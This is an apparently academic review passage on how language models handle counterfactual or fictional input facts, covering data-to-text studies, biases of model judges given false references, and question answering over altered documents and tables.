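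The comparison did not include counterfactual triples as a separate group, so it cannot show whether a method scores true and false facts equally strictly, which is what matters most for a conflict test. A method could reach an overall correlation of 0.73 and still score false facts much more strictly than true ones.

Human raters remain the standard for all of these methods. In the evaluation by Lango and Dušek, six specialists answered yes-or-no questions about additions, omissions and errors, and their average kappa was 0.83. People are too slow and expensive to label tens of thousands of outputs, so they are best used on the outputs that a program cannot label and on a random sample of the rest. Raters need a reminder to ignore whether the sentence is true, as Axelsson and Skantze's did.

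### When the judge knows the answer too

A judge that has stored the true fact faces the same conflict as the tested model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this conflict in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four collections, gave each question two reference answers, the original and a false one, and wrote a candidate answer to match each reference. A judge had to say whether a candidate was correct according to the reference provided, so the right verdict never depended on which answer was actually true.

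These are the results for some of the 13 judges on a collection of science questions, with false references drawn at random from answers of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

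The judges' most common error was rejecting candidates that matched the false reference, which correspond to correctly copied values in a conflict test. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, since half of the candidates did not match the reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. In a conflict test, the same error would mark recalled values as faithful.

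Memory is a convincing explanation for these errors, because accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference when the false reference was the answer the judge would have given. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Newer or reasoning judges did much better, but size alone did not help. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any collection.

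Lee and colleagues also found that random false references usually caused more errors than plausible ones. On the science questions, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points with random references and 22.0 with plausible ones. A tester who uses such a judge to compare near and distant replacements could mistake the judge's greater resistance to distant replacements for resistance in the models being tested.

The two kinds of error can also hide each other. Let *e* be the share of copied values that the judge rejects and *a* the share of recalled values that it accepts. If the model makes no other errors, the judge reports this share of faithful outputs:

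*c*(1 − *e*) + *ra*

Suppose a model copies 90% of the time and recalls 10%. If the judge labels 5% of the copied outputs as recalled (*e*) and 45% of the recalled outputs as copied (*a*), the errors cancel and it reports the correct total of 90% faithful outputs. It has still misjudged nine outputs in every 100, and almost half of the outputs it listed as recalled were really copied.

### Auditing the judge

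The difference between the versions is only as good as the judge's consistency across them. If *b* is the judge's average score minus the average human score on the same outputs, then

measured F − C = real F − C + (*b* on factual outputs − *b* on counterfactual outputs)

A judge that is too lenient only towards true facts creates the appearance of a conflict effect where none exists, though leniency by the same amount everywhere does no harm. *Task Matters* reports a case in which a judge rejected an answer that fitted its context because the content was false. An audit should therefore estimate *b* for each version, and Kochelka and colleagues provide the most complete example of how to do it.

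The judges did not know whether an output came from the factual or the counterfactual version. A second run tested whether this mattered by adding a line naming the version to the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, scored counterfactual outputs 0.25 points higher than before and factual ones about the same. Its agreement with human raters fell. Naming the version can remove or reverse a difference between versions, so the judge's prompt should not name it.

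To judge whether such a change is real, a tester needs to know how much the scores vary between identical runs. DeepSeek changed 11.1% of its scores when Kochelka and colleagues repeated the original run, and 23.5% when they named the version. Kimi K3, the other judge, changed 8.9% and 11.1% respectively, and its average score did not shift by more than chance could explain.

The researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand, with equal numbers from each version, language and range of model sizes, and used them to improve the judge's prompt. They then labelled another 108 outputs that they had not used to improve the prompt. This second sample was needed because a prompt can fit the quirks of the sample used to write it. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, fell from 0.555 on the first sample to 0.350 on the second, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71.

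Even Kimi's scores exceeded the human raters' by different amounts for different versions. Across both samples, it scored factual outputs 0.35 points higher than the human raters did, fictional ones 0.25 higher and counterfactual ones 0.16 higher. The 0.19-point gap between the factual and counterfactual excesses is several times the difference between Kimi's scores for these versions in the full data. Such a gap can arise even if the judge doesn't recognise a triple as false. For example, it may be more likely to overlook a missing detail when it has learned the fact in training.

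Subtracting these gaps from the full results would be wrong, because the sample is not typical of the full data. The researchers chose extra low-scoring outputs to have enough errors to study, and a judge can overrate a bad output by more than a perfect one. To correct the results, a tester has to weight the sample back to the proportions in the full data first, or draw a second sample at random from each version.

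The sample also has to be large enough to detect the effect in question. Kochelka and colleagues had 216 outputs per version. With that many outputs, yes-or-no labels and a judge that is wrong 5% of the time, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about ±4 points. An audit of this size could reveal a bias like GPT-4o's but not one of 2 points, so a conflict effect of 2 points would remain in doubt.

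A second judge from a different model family is an easy further check. If both judges find a similar difference between the versions, that difference is less likely to come from a quirk of one model, though both judges may still have stored the same famous facts. If they disagree, people should label a random sample of the disputed outputs from each version. Kochelka and colleagues had good reason to take this step, since their choice of judge changed the size of the apparent conflict severalfold.

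## Results for text written from triples

Language models that write sentences from triples usually keep to the triples, even false ones. In the largest test so far, making the triples false lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge's bias could explain the whole drop. Tests of older models gave less consistent results, partly because of how researchers built and scored the tests.

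### ChatGPT on 70 small graphs

In 2023, Axelsson and Skantze tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It came fifth of 17 systems by one word-overlap score on the 1,779 true inputs of the WebNLG 2020 challenge, with no examples of the task in its prompt. The model may have seen that data in training, so they used new facts to compare true and false inputs. They sampled 70 graphs from Wikidata, each with seven connected triples around one person, and made a counterfactual and a fictional version of each. ChatGPT turned the first triple into a sentence and then added the other six to the text.

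Crowdworkers barely agreed on which triples the texts expressed. Their kappa was only 0.016, so the researchers classified all 1,470 triples themselves:

| Version | Stated | Contradicted | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 17 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 12 | 8 |
| Fictional | 468 | 9 | 13 |

ChatGPT stated about 96% of the triples correctly in every version, and the factual and counterfactual totals differ by one triple. The kinds of error varied between versions. ChatGPT contradicted factual triples more often than counterfactual ones, and it omitted fictional triples most often.

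The factual version had the most contradictions, but if simple recall caused them, most should have occurred in the counterfactual version. A recalled value agrees with a true triple unless Wikidata or the model is wrong, and the model has nothing to recall for a fictional triple.

Perhaps ChatGPT recognised the people and places in the factual graphs and so tended to cover every triple, sometimes wrongly, but dropped triples with unfamiliar names. Axelsson and Skantze did not test this. The difference in contradictions could also be chance. The factual and fictional versions had 26 between them, split 17 to 9, and 26 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 17% of the time. The difference in omissions is less likely to be chance. There were 15, split 13 to 2, and 15 tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time. Both calculations treat the triples as independent,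 but each text covers seven of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these percentages imply.

In the researchers' own tests, too, how well the texts covered the triples differed clearly only between the factual and fictional versions. They conclude that a model's knowledge affects how likely it is to misstate or omit information. This is plausible for omissions, but their data do not show that a conflicting answer in the model's memory causes errors. The counterfactual graphs were poorly suited to testing this because most of the randomly drawn people in them were probably obscure.

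ChatGPT also added information that was not in the triples to 12 of the 70 factual texts, 10 of the counterfactual ones and 9 of the fictional ones, a difference well within chance. It typically added that the person was "survived by" a spouse or child, when the triples included the relative's name but not who died first. ChatGPT made this mistake about invented people too, so it was probably reproducing a stock phrase from biographies.

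### Obituaries with placeholders

Another 2023 experiment let a program fill in the values, so that the model had less opportunity to recall them. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected records of 167 famous scientists, such as Albert Einstein and Louis Pasteur, and made counterfactual variants of them. GPT-3.5 then wrote obituaries in two ways. In the ordinary condition, it wrote every value itself. With the researchers' method, SymGen, it could write a field name, such as "place of birth", as a placeholder, which a program replaced with the value from the record. If the record gives Lisbon as the birthplace, the program inserts "Lisbon" even if the model has learned a different birthplace.

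To score the obituaries, GPT-3.5 answered questions such as where the person studied, using only the text, and a program compared the answers with the record. These are the shares of correct answers, leaving out questions to which GPT-3.5 found no answer in the text:

| Prompt | Ordinary text | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| Two examples | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Placeholders removed about a fifth of the errors in the ordinary texts when the prompt had no examples, and almost none when it had two. This suggests that recalled values did not cause most of the errors, because placeholders should have removed the errors that recall caused. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs slightly from the record.

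This is only indirect evidence. The scores combine true and altered records, so an effect on the altered ones would be diluted. GPT-3.5 could also write a value out in full instead of using a placeholder, and it had the same memory when it answered the questions as when it wrote the texts. But the scientists were famous, so the altered records probably contradicted more stored facts than Axelsson and Skantze's random people did.

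### Word overlap in the GEM shared task

The 2024 GEM shared task repeated the three-version design with more inputs and several systems. Half of the task used WebNLG's triples from DBpedia, and half used new triples from Wikidata. Each half had three versions, making six test sets. Mille and colleagues drew 180 inputs from each set, 30 of each size from two to seven triples. English texts from seven teams remained in the published results, though one team wrote texts only for the DBpedia half.

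The first results were word-overlap scores. On the Wikidata inputs, almost every system unexpectedly scored higher on counterfactual data than on factual data. The BLEU score of DCU-NLG-PBN, a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral 7B, rose from 24.0 to 30.3. On the DBpedia inputs, its score fell from 29.1 to 25.2, as the organisers had expected.

The RDFpyrealb system writes sentences with handwritten rules and has no stored facts about the people in the data, yet its score on the Wikidata inputs also rose, from 20.0 to 25.1. The models' memories therefore did not cause the rise. The cause must be the names or the reference texts with which the metric compares the outputs.

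The reference texts could explain the difference in scores. Crowdworkers wrote a separate one for each version of each input, and one of the organisers checked 60 of them and found problems in 20. Some left out facts, some reversed a relation, and some contained irrelevant pasted text. Added information was most noticeable in the factual references, which suggested that some workers had used language models despite instructions not to. If a worker expresses the Warsaw triple as "Marie Curie, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was born in Warsaw", the faithful output "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" loses points for being shorter and for putting "was" directly after "Curie". A worker given Lisbon may add less, so the same kind of output scores higher.

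This explanation is incomplete, because crowdworkers also wrote the DBpedia references, and there the factual inputs scored highest. Names could also contribute, since each correctly copied name would add more matching words if the random replacements happened to be longer. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, which reports the human evaluation, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) also suspect the reference texts but leave the question open. Their human raters gave almost every system lower scores on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs than on the factual ones, the opposite of the pattern in the overlap scores. Word overlap is therefore unsuitable for comparing versions unless the reference texts are also parallel.

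### Human ratings of the same texts

At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The most relevant criterion for a conflict test is "no additions", meaning that the text contains only information from the input. The table gives the average ratings for the six systems that wrote English texts for all the test sets. As before, F − N is the apparent effect of unfamiliar names, and N − C is the apparent effect of conflict.

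| System | Main method | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual | F − N | N − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompted language models | 5.88 | 5.76 | 5.33 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.82 | 5.43 | 5.54 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.32 | 5.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.25 | 5.19 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
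| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.28 | 4.49 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small model | 4.63 | 4.24 | 4.06 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

SaarLST, which looked up similar WebNLG examples and put them in the prompt, shows the clearest sign of a conflict. Its rating fell by 5.88 − 5.33 = 0.55 points between the factual and counterfactual inputs. RDFpyrealb's fell by 5.27 − 5.19 = 0.08. If odd inputs affect both systems equally, 0.47 points of SaarLST's drop need another explanation. Comparing the counterfactual inputs with the fictional ones removes the effect of unfamiliar names as well:

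0.43 − 0.06 = 0.37

On a scale with six points between its ends, this is a drop of about 6%.

The other systems don't show a consistent effect. For DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing, invented names were harder than false facts, so N − C is negative. The Ohio State team's Spanish texts showed the reverse, with raters giving them 5.84 on fictional inputs and 5.50 on counterfactual ones, although the team had fine-tuned the same kind of model for both languages. Because the conflict effect changes sign between languages, it could easily come from the items or the raters.

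The ratings also depend on more than whether a text adds facts. RDFpyrealb uses rules and cannot recall facts about anybody, but it scored only 5.27 on factual data. Human-written WebNLG texts scored 5.05 on the factual DBpedia inputs, below SaarLST's 5.61, although WebNLG's writers were supposed to add nothing. Sedoc and colleagues found that people who rated a text as fluent also tended to rate it as accurate, and they think fluency influenced the accuracy ratings.

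SaarLST's fluency rating fell from 6.11 on factual inputs to 5.88 on counterfactual ones, while RDFpyrealb's stayed at 4.52. Raters may have marked SaarLST down for additions partly because its counterfactual texts read less well. RDFpyrealb can't control for this because it is a rule-based program whose sentences are equally clumsy in every version, which weakens the comparison between the two systems.

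Four language models that judged the same texts gave SaarLST a smaller drop, from 6.86 to 6.66, and lowered RDFpyrealb's score from 6.73 to 6.68. They agree on the direction, but they often gave the maximum score of 7, which leaves little room for differences between versions.

These averages also combine the DBpedia and Wikidata inputs, and the organisers did not select facts that each system had stored. The significance tests compare different systems on one version rather than one system across versions. SaarLST probably had some extra trouble with counterfactual inputs, but the ratings do not show whether it wrote recalled values, invented details or awkward sentences that raters disliked.

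### Nine open models and local facts

Kochelka and colleagues tested much newer models in 2026, again with three versions of each input. They turned questions about the Czech Republic and Slovakia into 2,847 sets of one to nine triples. Nine open-weight models expressed every set as text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany, which produced 102,492 texts.

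The language model Kimi K3 scored each text for faithfulness. The table shows its average scores for the 912 facts that have all three versions. The last column shows how often the models correctly labelled an input as factual, fictional or counterfactual; random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
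| Large (Qwen3.5 122B, gpt-oss-120b) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 52–54% |
| Medium (Gemma 4 31B and E4B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3.5 9B) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 38–53% |
| Small (Gemma 4 E2B, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 1.7B) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 33–36% |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 | |

Before rounding, the counterfactual penalty is 0.049 points and the fictional penalty is 0.030. Unfamiliar names therefore account for more than half of the difference between true and false inputs, leaving 0.019 points for conflict. The total penalty is small, equivalent to about one text in 80 falling from 5 to 1, but with so many texts it is larger than chance would explain.

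The output language and the number of triples affected scores far more than whether the facts were counterfactual. Across all models, the average score was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, a difference almost 30 times the counterfactual penalty. Most of this gap came from the small models, which averaged 1.43 in Upper Sorbian because they often wrote in another language or copied the triples unchanged. Sets of four to nine triples scored 0.17 points lower than single triples.

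The penalty for counterfactual inputs is also larger for the small models, at about 0.07 points, than for the large ones, at about 0.02. A conflict with stored facts should produce the opposite pattern, because larger models store more facts, and the small models could hardly tell true inputs from false ones. The large models' scores are so close to the maximum of 5 that a small effect might not show. But the small models' penalty probably reflects the difficulty of odd combinations of names more than any stored answer. Kimi's fluency scores support this explanation, since they were 0.071 points lower for counterfactual inputs, a larger drop than in faithfulness.

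### How the judge changed the result

When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, between three and four times Kimi's figure. On its own, that result would look like reasonable evidence that models have difficulty with inputs that contradict their memory.

Kimi is the more reliable of the two, because its scores agreed better with the human labels. Claude Opus 5 agreed best of the five judges compared, with weighted kappas of 0.776 on the main sample and 0.755 on the second, but it would have cost too much to run on all 102,492 texts.

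Even Kimi's estimate of the penalty may be too high. In the labelled samples, its scores were biased by 0.19 points in favour of factual texts, which is about four times the whole penalty. The bias may be smaller in the full data, but even a quarter of it would be enough to remove the effect. Kochelka and colleagues rightly conclude from their data that they can't cleanly separate the penalty from the judge's bias and the general difficulty of unusual inputs.

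The types of error found also depended on the judge. When the large models had labelled an input counterfactual, Kimi found unsupported information in 0.7% of their texts, and DeepSeek found it in 10.7%. The table below shows the percentage of texts in which Kimi found each of three types of error. The rows show how the model labelled the input, not whether the input was true.

| Models | Label given by the model | Unsupported information | Wrong entity | Wrong language or raw triples |
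|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Factual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Large | Fictional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large | Counterfactual | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Small | Factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | 20.6 |
| Small | Fictional | 12.8 | 4.7 | 23.7 |
| Small | Counterfactual | 7.2 | 3.4 | 34.6 |

The large models made hardly any of these errors, whatever label they gave. If recalled values were a common problem, wrong entities should be most frequent for inputs that a model labelled false. Among the small models, they are most frequent for inputs labelled fictional, but that row mainly describes Tiny Aya, which labelled 78% of all inputs fictional, compared with 1% for Gemma 4 E2B. Differences between the rows for small models are therefore partly differences between the models.

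Models were not reliably less faithful to inputs they labelled counterfactual, either. In Kimi's ratings, five of the nine models scored higher on inputs they labelled factual than on those they labelled counterfactual, two scored lower, and two showed no clear difference. Averaged over the models, true inputs scored 4.34 when labelled counterfactual and 4.47 when labelled factual. That gap of 0.13 is larger than the drop in score for inputs that really are false. It could mean that treating an input as false affects how a model writes about it, but complicated or badly worded triples might just be harder both to recognise as true and to put into words.

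### Telling models to accept false triples

In their second run, Kochelka and colleagues extended the standard prompt with an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, but the scores barely changed. The average over all inputs fell by 0.012 points, and factual inputs still scored highest and counterfactual ones lowest. About 89% of the texts received the same score as before, and nearly half were identical word for word. This differs from question answering, where Jeripity Venkata found that instructions could switch models from one source to the other. Those instructions named different sources, whereas both of Kochelka and colleagues' prompts named the triples, so a model that already followed the triples had little to change.

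Llama 4 Scout's average score changed the most, falling by 0.188 points, from 4.77 to 4.59. The researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian, such as leaving in the vertical bars that separate the parts of a triple. Gemma 4 E2B's score rose by 0.121.

Llama 4 Scout also produced the clearest cases of recall. When a counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous defeat of the Bohemian estates near Prague, to 2013, the model wrote the correct year, 1620, which counts as a recalled value. Its text about the Karel Kryl album explicitly rejected the false release date and counts as a mixed output.

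Such cases prove that a model can override a triple despite clear instructions, but not how often this happens, because a score from 1 to 5 does not distinguish recalled values from invented ones. A model that replaced a triple's date with a recalled one in one of every 200 texts, and made no other mistakes, would still average well above 4.9.

### Why the estimates differ

The penalty in this test is much smaller than in Lango and Dušek's comparison, where Llama 3.3's penalty was still 15.8 percentage points after subtracting the rule-based control. This is partly because their figure counts every text with any addition as a failure, while a text with one small addition loses only one point on Kochelka and colleagues' scale. Llama 3.3 also judged its own texts in their comparison, which may have inflated the figure.

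The choice of facts matters as well. Models have not stored many of these local facts, which dilutes the effect of any conflict. If they knew 40% of the contradicted facts, about the share of questions that the best open model answered for Libovický and colleagues, and all of the 0.049 points came from those, the penalty for a real conflict would be

0.049 / 0.4 ≈ 0.12

The true share is probably lower than 40%, because the alterations replaced subjects as well as objects. If it were 10%, the penalty would be about 0.5 points, which is no longer negligible. Telling which figure is closer would require closed-book questions about each altered triple. The test therefore shows that false local data cause little trouble on average, which is useful to anyone generating text from such data, but it is weak evidence about famous facts.

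### Current models on true triples

Priyanka and colleagues tested recent models on three standard collections of true triples in October 2026. True triples can't separate copying from recall, but they show how many errors remain when nothing contradicts the model's memory. The researchers compared four prompted models (GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Granite 4.2 30B and Nemotron 3 Ultra) with two older-style systems they had fine-tuned for the task.

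The prompted models scored almost as well as the fine-tuned systems on word overlap. The fine-tuned T5-large led on the 2017 version of WebNLG with a BLEU score of 58.6, against 55.5 for Nemotron, while Gemma was slightly ahead on the 2020 version. The prompted models were judged more faithful to the triples. A DeepSeek judge found a faithfulness error in 4.5–9.7% of their texts from the 2017 data, compared with 17.5% for T5-large and 23.2% for the other fine-tuned system. A second judge, from the GLM family, found fewer errors for every system, and again fewer for the prompted models than for the fine-tuned ones.

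The researchers then checked by hand the texts that T5-large and Nemotron wrote for the same 110 graphs. They found faithfulness errors in 14 of T5-large's texts and nine of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance. Only T5-large misspelled names, changed values or reversed relations. All nine of Nemotron's errors were plausible details that the triples did not contain. T5-large also left out at least one triple in 11 texts, and Nemotron in only one.

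The check found no altered values in 110 texts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3%, so it can't rule out occasional substitutions. But the result suggests that a strong current model is more likely to add something than to replace a value. These additions may come from memory even when every given value is correct, and a search for altered values alone would miss them.

Language-model judges are poor at finding such details. The two judges together flagged only one of the 12 unsupported additions that people found in the two systems' texts, although they caught most of the contradictions and changed names. These detection rates may be too high, because one author labelled the texts and a second could see the judges' explanations when settling disputes. Kochelka and colleagues used different judges and prompts, but if Kimi has the same weakness, it will also miss some of what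 models add from memory.

None of these studies tested altered triples on the strongest closed models. GPT-5 mini received only true triples, and Kochelka and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges. The nearest result is for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which they also used to write texts. Kimi gave its texts average scores of 4.94 on factual, 4.92 on fictional and 4.91 on counterfactual inputs, although it labelled only 49% of the inputs correctly. With averages this close to the maximum, a 1–5 scale can hardly distinguish strong models. Counting recalled values would be more sensitive but would require many items. A model that recalls the true value for one altered fact in 200 would produce only about five recalled values in 1,000 outputs.

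## Results for question answering and reasoning

Models that restate false triples almost without error make more mistakes when they have to reason from false facts. To restate a triple that says Marie Curie was born in Lisbon, a model only has to copy "Lisbon". To say whether she was born south of Paris, it has to keep using Lisbon as it reasons, and at any step it could use her real birthplace, Warsaw, instead. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the task. In one test with altered tables, GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it had to look up a single false value, but lost 19 points when it had to combine several.

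### Real and invented documents

Tighidet and colleagues built *MemoReason* from the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme. Each article has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer types. The question types are extraction (finding a stated fact), arithmetic, time, and "inference", which covers other reasoning. The answer either changes when the article's names and numbers change, stays the same, or is missing from the article, in which case the model should say so.

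Each article also has ten fictional versions, which makes 12,000 fictional questions to compare with 1,200 factual ones. In one fictional question, the model must work out how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of its governing council in 1949. Faulty items probably explain little of the result, given the consistency rules and about 200 hours of human annotation.

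The table gives accuracy in per cent and drops in percentage points. The last column covers only arithmetic, time and inference questions whose answers change.

| Model | Factual | Fictional | Overall drop | Drop on reasoning, answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
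| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

The drop of "up to 15.7%" reported in the paper's abstract overstates the general effect, since it comes from one model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on inference questions whose answers change. The overall drops of 1.3 to 5.3 points understate the effect, because two thirds of the questions have answers that stay the same or that the article does not contain. The last column is the fairest summary. Its values are similar for all nine models, and each is larger than chance would explain.

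Scores also fell on extraction questions whose answers change. gpt-oss-120b lost 7.8 points, about as much as on reasoning questions, and OLMo 3 7B Think lost 9.3, compared with 8.1 on reasoning questions. Familiar content seems to help even when the model only has to find a fact.

These drops correspond to F − N, so they combine the effect of losing useful memorized knowledge with any difficulty caused by the invented names. Questions whose answers stay the same help separate these effects, because the model reads the same invented names but does not have to produce a new answer. On reasoning questions of this kind, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the fictional versions. The invented names therefore probably cause a minor part of the loss, although some of the other questions also require the model to write an invented name, which this comparison does not test.

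Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names appeared in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think. They did not find the largest drops in articles full of common names (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero), though one might expect this if memory helps. However, all the articles are about famous subjects, so the test covered only a narrow range of name frequencies.

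### Why recall explains few of the errors

On reasoning questions, only 1.0–3.2% of wrong answers matched the real article's answer. This share, called the Shortcut Rate, tracks errors that could have come from a model giving the answer it has stored for the real article instead of reasoning.

The paper presents this as a share of all failures, but an appendix defines it as the average of each question's share, counting questions with no failures as zero. This considerably lowers the figure for a strong model with few failures. Claude's rate on extraction questions is 1.0%, with 41 failures, and 1% of 41 is less than half an answer. The figure makes sense if Claude gave the old answer every time it failed on one question out of 100, which could be anything from one to ten of the 41 failures.

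For the 300 reasoning questions whose answers change, the same arithmetic shows that Claude's rate of 2.0% is compatible with recalled answers making up between 2% and 19% of its 325 failures. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models. The main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, since at least four fifths of every model's failures are something other than the original answer.

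The rate also puts a ceiling on *r*, the recalled share of all outputs. Every question has ten fictional versions, so the share of all ten that reproduce the old answer cannot exceed the share of the failed ones that do:

*r* ≤ Shortcut Rate

Claude recalled the old answer in at most 2.0% of its outputs, while its accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Direct recall accounts for less than half of the accuracy drop in each of the nine models.

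Invented names may fail to trigger a model's stored answers. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on four models by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates, which is much closer to a counterfactual triple. The Shortcut Rate on reasoning questions was then 2.0–3.2%, which was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher for each model than with everything invented. Real names may prompt only slightly more recall.

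However, the Shortcut Rate misses recall in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a document changes Curie's birth year from 1867 to 1875 and her death year from 1934 to 1940, and a question asks how many years lie between them. The answer is 65 according to the document and 67 according to the model's stored facts. A model that recalls 1867 but copies 1940 will answer 73, which matches neither. To detect this, a tester has to work out the answer that each mixture of true and false values would give, and add these answers to the key as a separate category.

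A low rate of recalled answers among the errors on fictional documents does not rule out recall on the true ones. If Claude answers some factual questions from memory but has to reason about the fictional versions, its accuracy will fall on the fictional versions even if none of its errors are recalled answers.

### Half-invented documents and longer reasoning

A partly invented document makes false statements about real people and places, so it contradicts what a model has learned as well as containing unfamiliar material. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on such documents, and in six of them accuracy was lowest when 50–80% of the entities were replaced. Accuracy was only 0.4–0.9 points higher when all of them were replaced, and the researchers did not show that this difference was more than chance.

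Claude scored 95.7% on the true documents, 91.9% with 80% of the entities replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. If the loss from unfamiliar content were proportional to its share, it would be 2.7 points at 80%, and conflict would account for the other 1.1 of the 3.8 points lost. This estimate is rough because the loss may not be proportional, but it suggests that conflict lowered Claude's score less than unfamiliarity did.

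More reasoning made models more accurate without making them less dependent on familiar content. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons at length before it answers, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and by 12.6 on fictional ones. The difference between factual and fictional was therefore larger for the model that reasoned more. With gpt-oss-20b, the researchers could vary the effort directly:

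| Reasoning effort | Factual | Fictional | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3 | 89.9 | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7 | 88.3 | 4.4 |

The differences between the three drops could be due to chance. High effort was also less accurate than medium effort on both versions, so testers cannot assume that the highest setting gives a model's best accuracy.

### False values that take several steps to use

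*MemoReason* mostly measures unfamiliarity, so testing conflict requires false statements about real things. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered a football database by swapping facts such as capitals, stadiums and players' citizenships among real countries, clubs and people. They left the links between the tables intact. They tested ten models on 214 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair using the true tables and the other using the false ones.

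The questions have three levels. The first needs one row of one table, and the second follows a link, for example from a player to his country and on to its capital. At the third level, the model also has to find the relevant rows, for instance by sorting a player's transfers by date. The table shows accuracy with true and false data for the four best models:

| Model | One row (true / false) | Linked tables (true / false) | Several steps (true / false) |
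|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 / 100 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 72.2 | 59.5 / 44.6 |

These models had almost no trouble looking up a false value, which agrees with the results for restating triples. All four lost accuracy when they had to follow a link. The accuracy gap grew at both steps only for GPT-5.4-Mini. For the other three, it was smaller at the third level than at the second, although Wang and Liu conclude that it grows as the reasoning gets harder. The groups are also small, and GPT-5.4-Mini's 19-point gap is 14 questions out of 74.

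The cause of these gaps is less certain. Wang and Liu did not ask the models about the facts without the tables or count how many wrong answers matched the true database, and few models can have memorized the height and preferred foot of every player. GPT-4o scored the answers, and it often rejects correct answers when the reference is false. But it did not reject all false values, since it accepted those at the first level.

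Wang and Liu report that many of the models' explanations appealed to real-world facts, but a model that mentions a true fact has not necessarily based its answer on it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. The reasoning in the two answers was nearly as similar (0.78 on an embedding scale) as in pairs with the same answer (0.82). This score mostly reflects the topic, so it may miss a small but decisive difference in the argument. In one pair, Claude recited the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki before accepting that he was a politician in one answer and rejecting it in the other.

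Other researchers have found similar difficulties with reasoning over several steps. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested whether models could combine a new premise with facts learned in training, and found that they often used only the learned facts. Feng and Chen (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, found that giving a model updated facts could lead to worse answers than giving it none, and that answers got worse with more updates. Some models failed to adopt the new facts, and some adopted them but then reasoned badly, so a wrong final answer alone does not show that a model relied on memory instead of the input.

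### One conflict, five tasks

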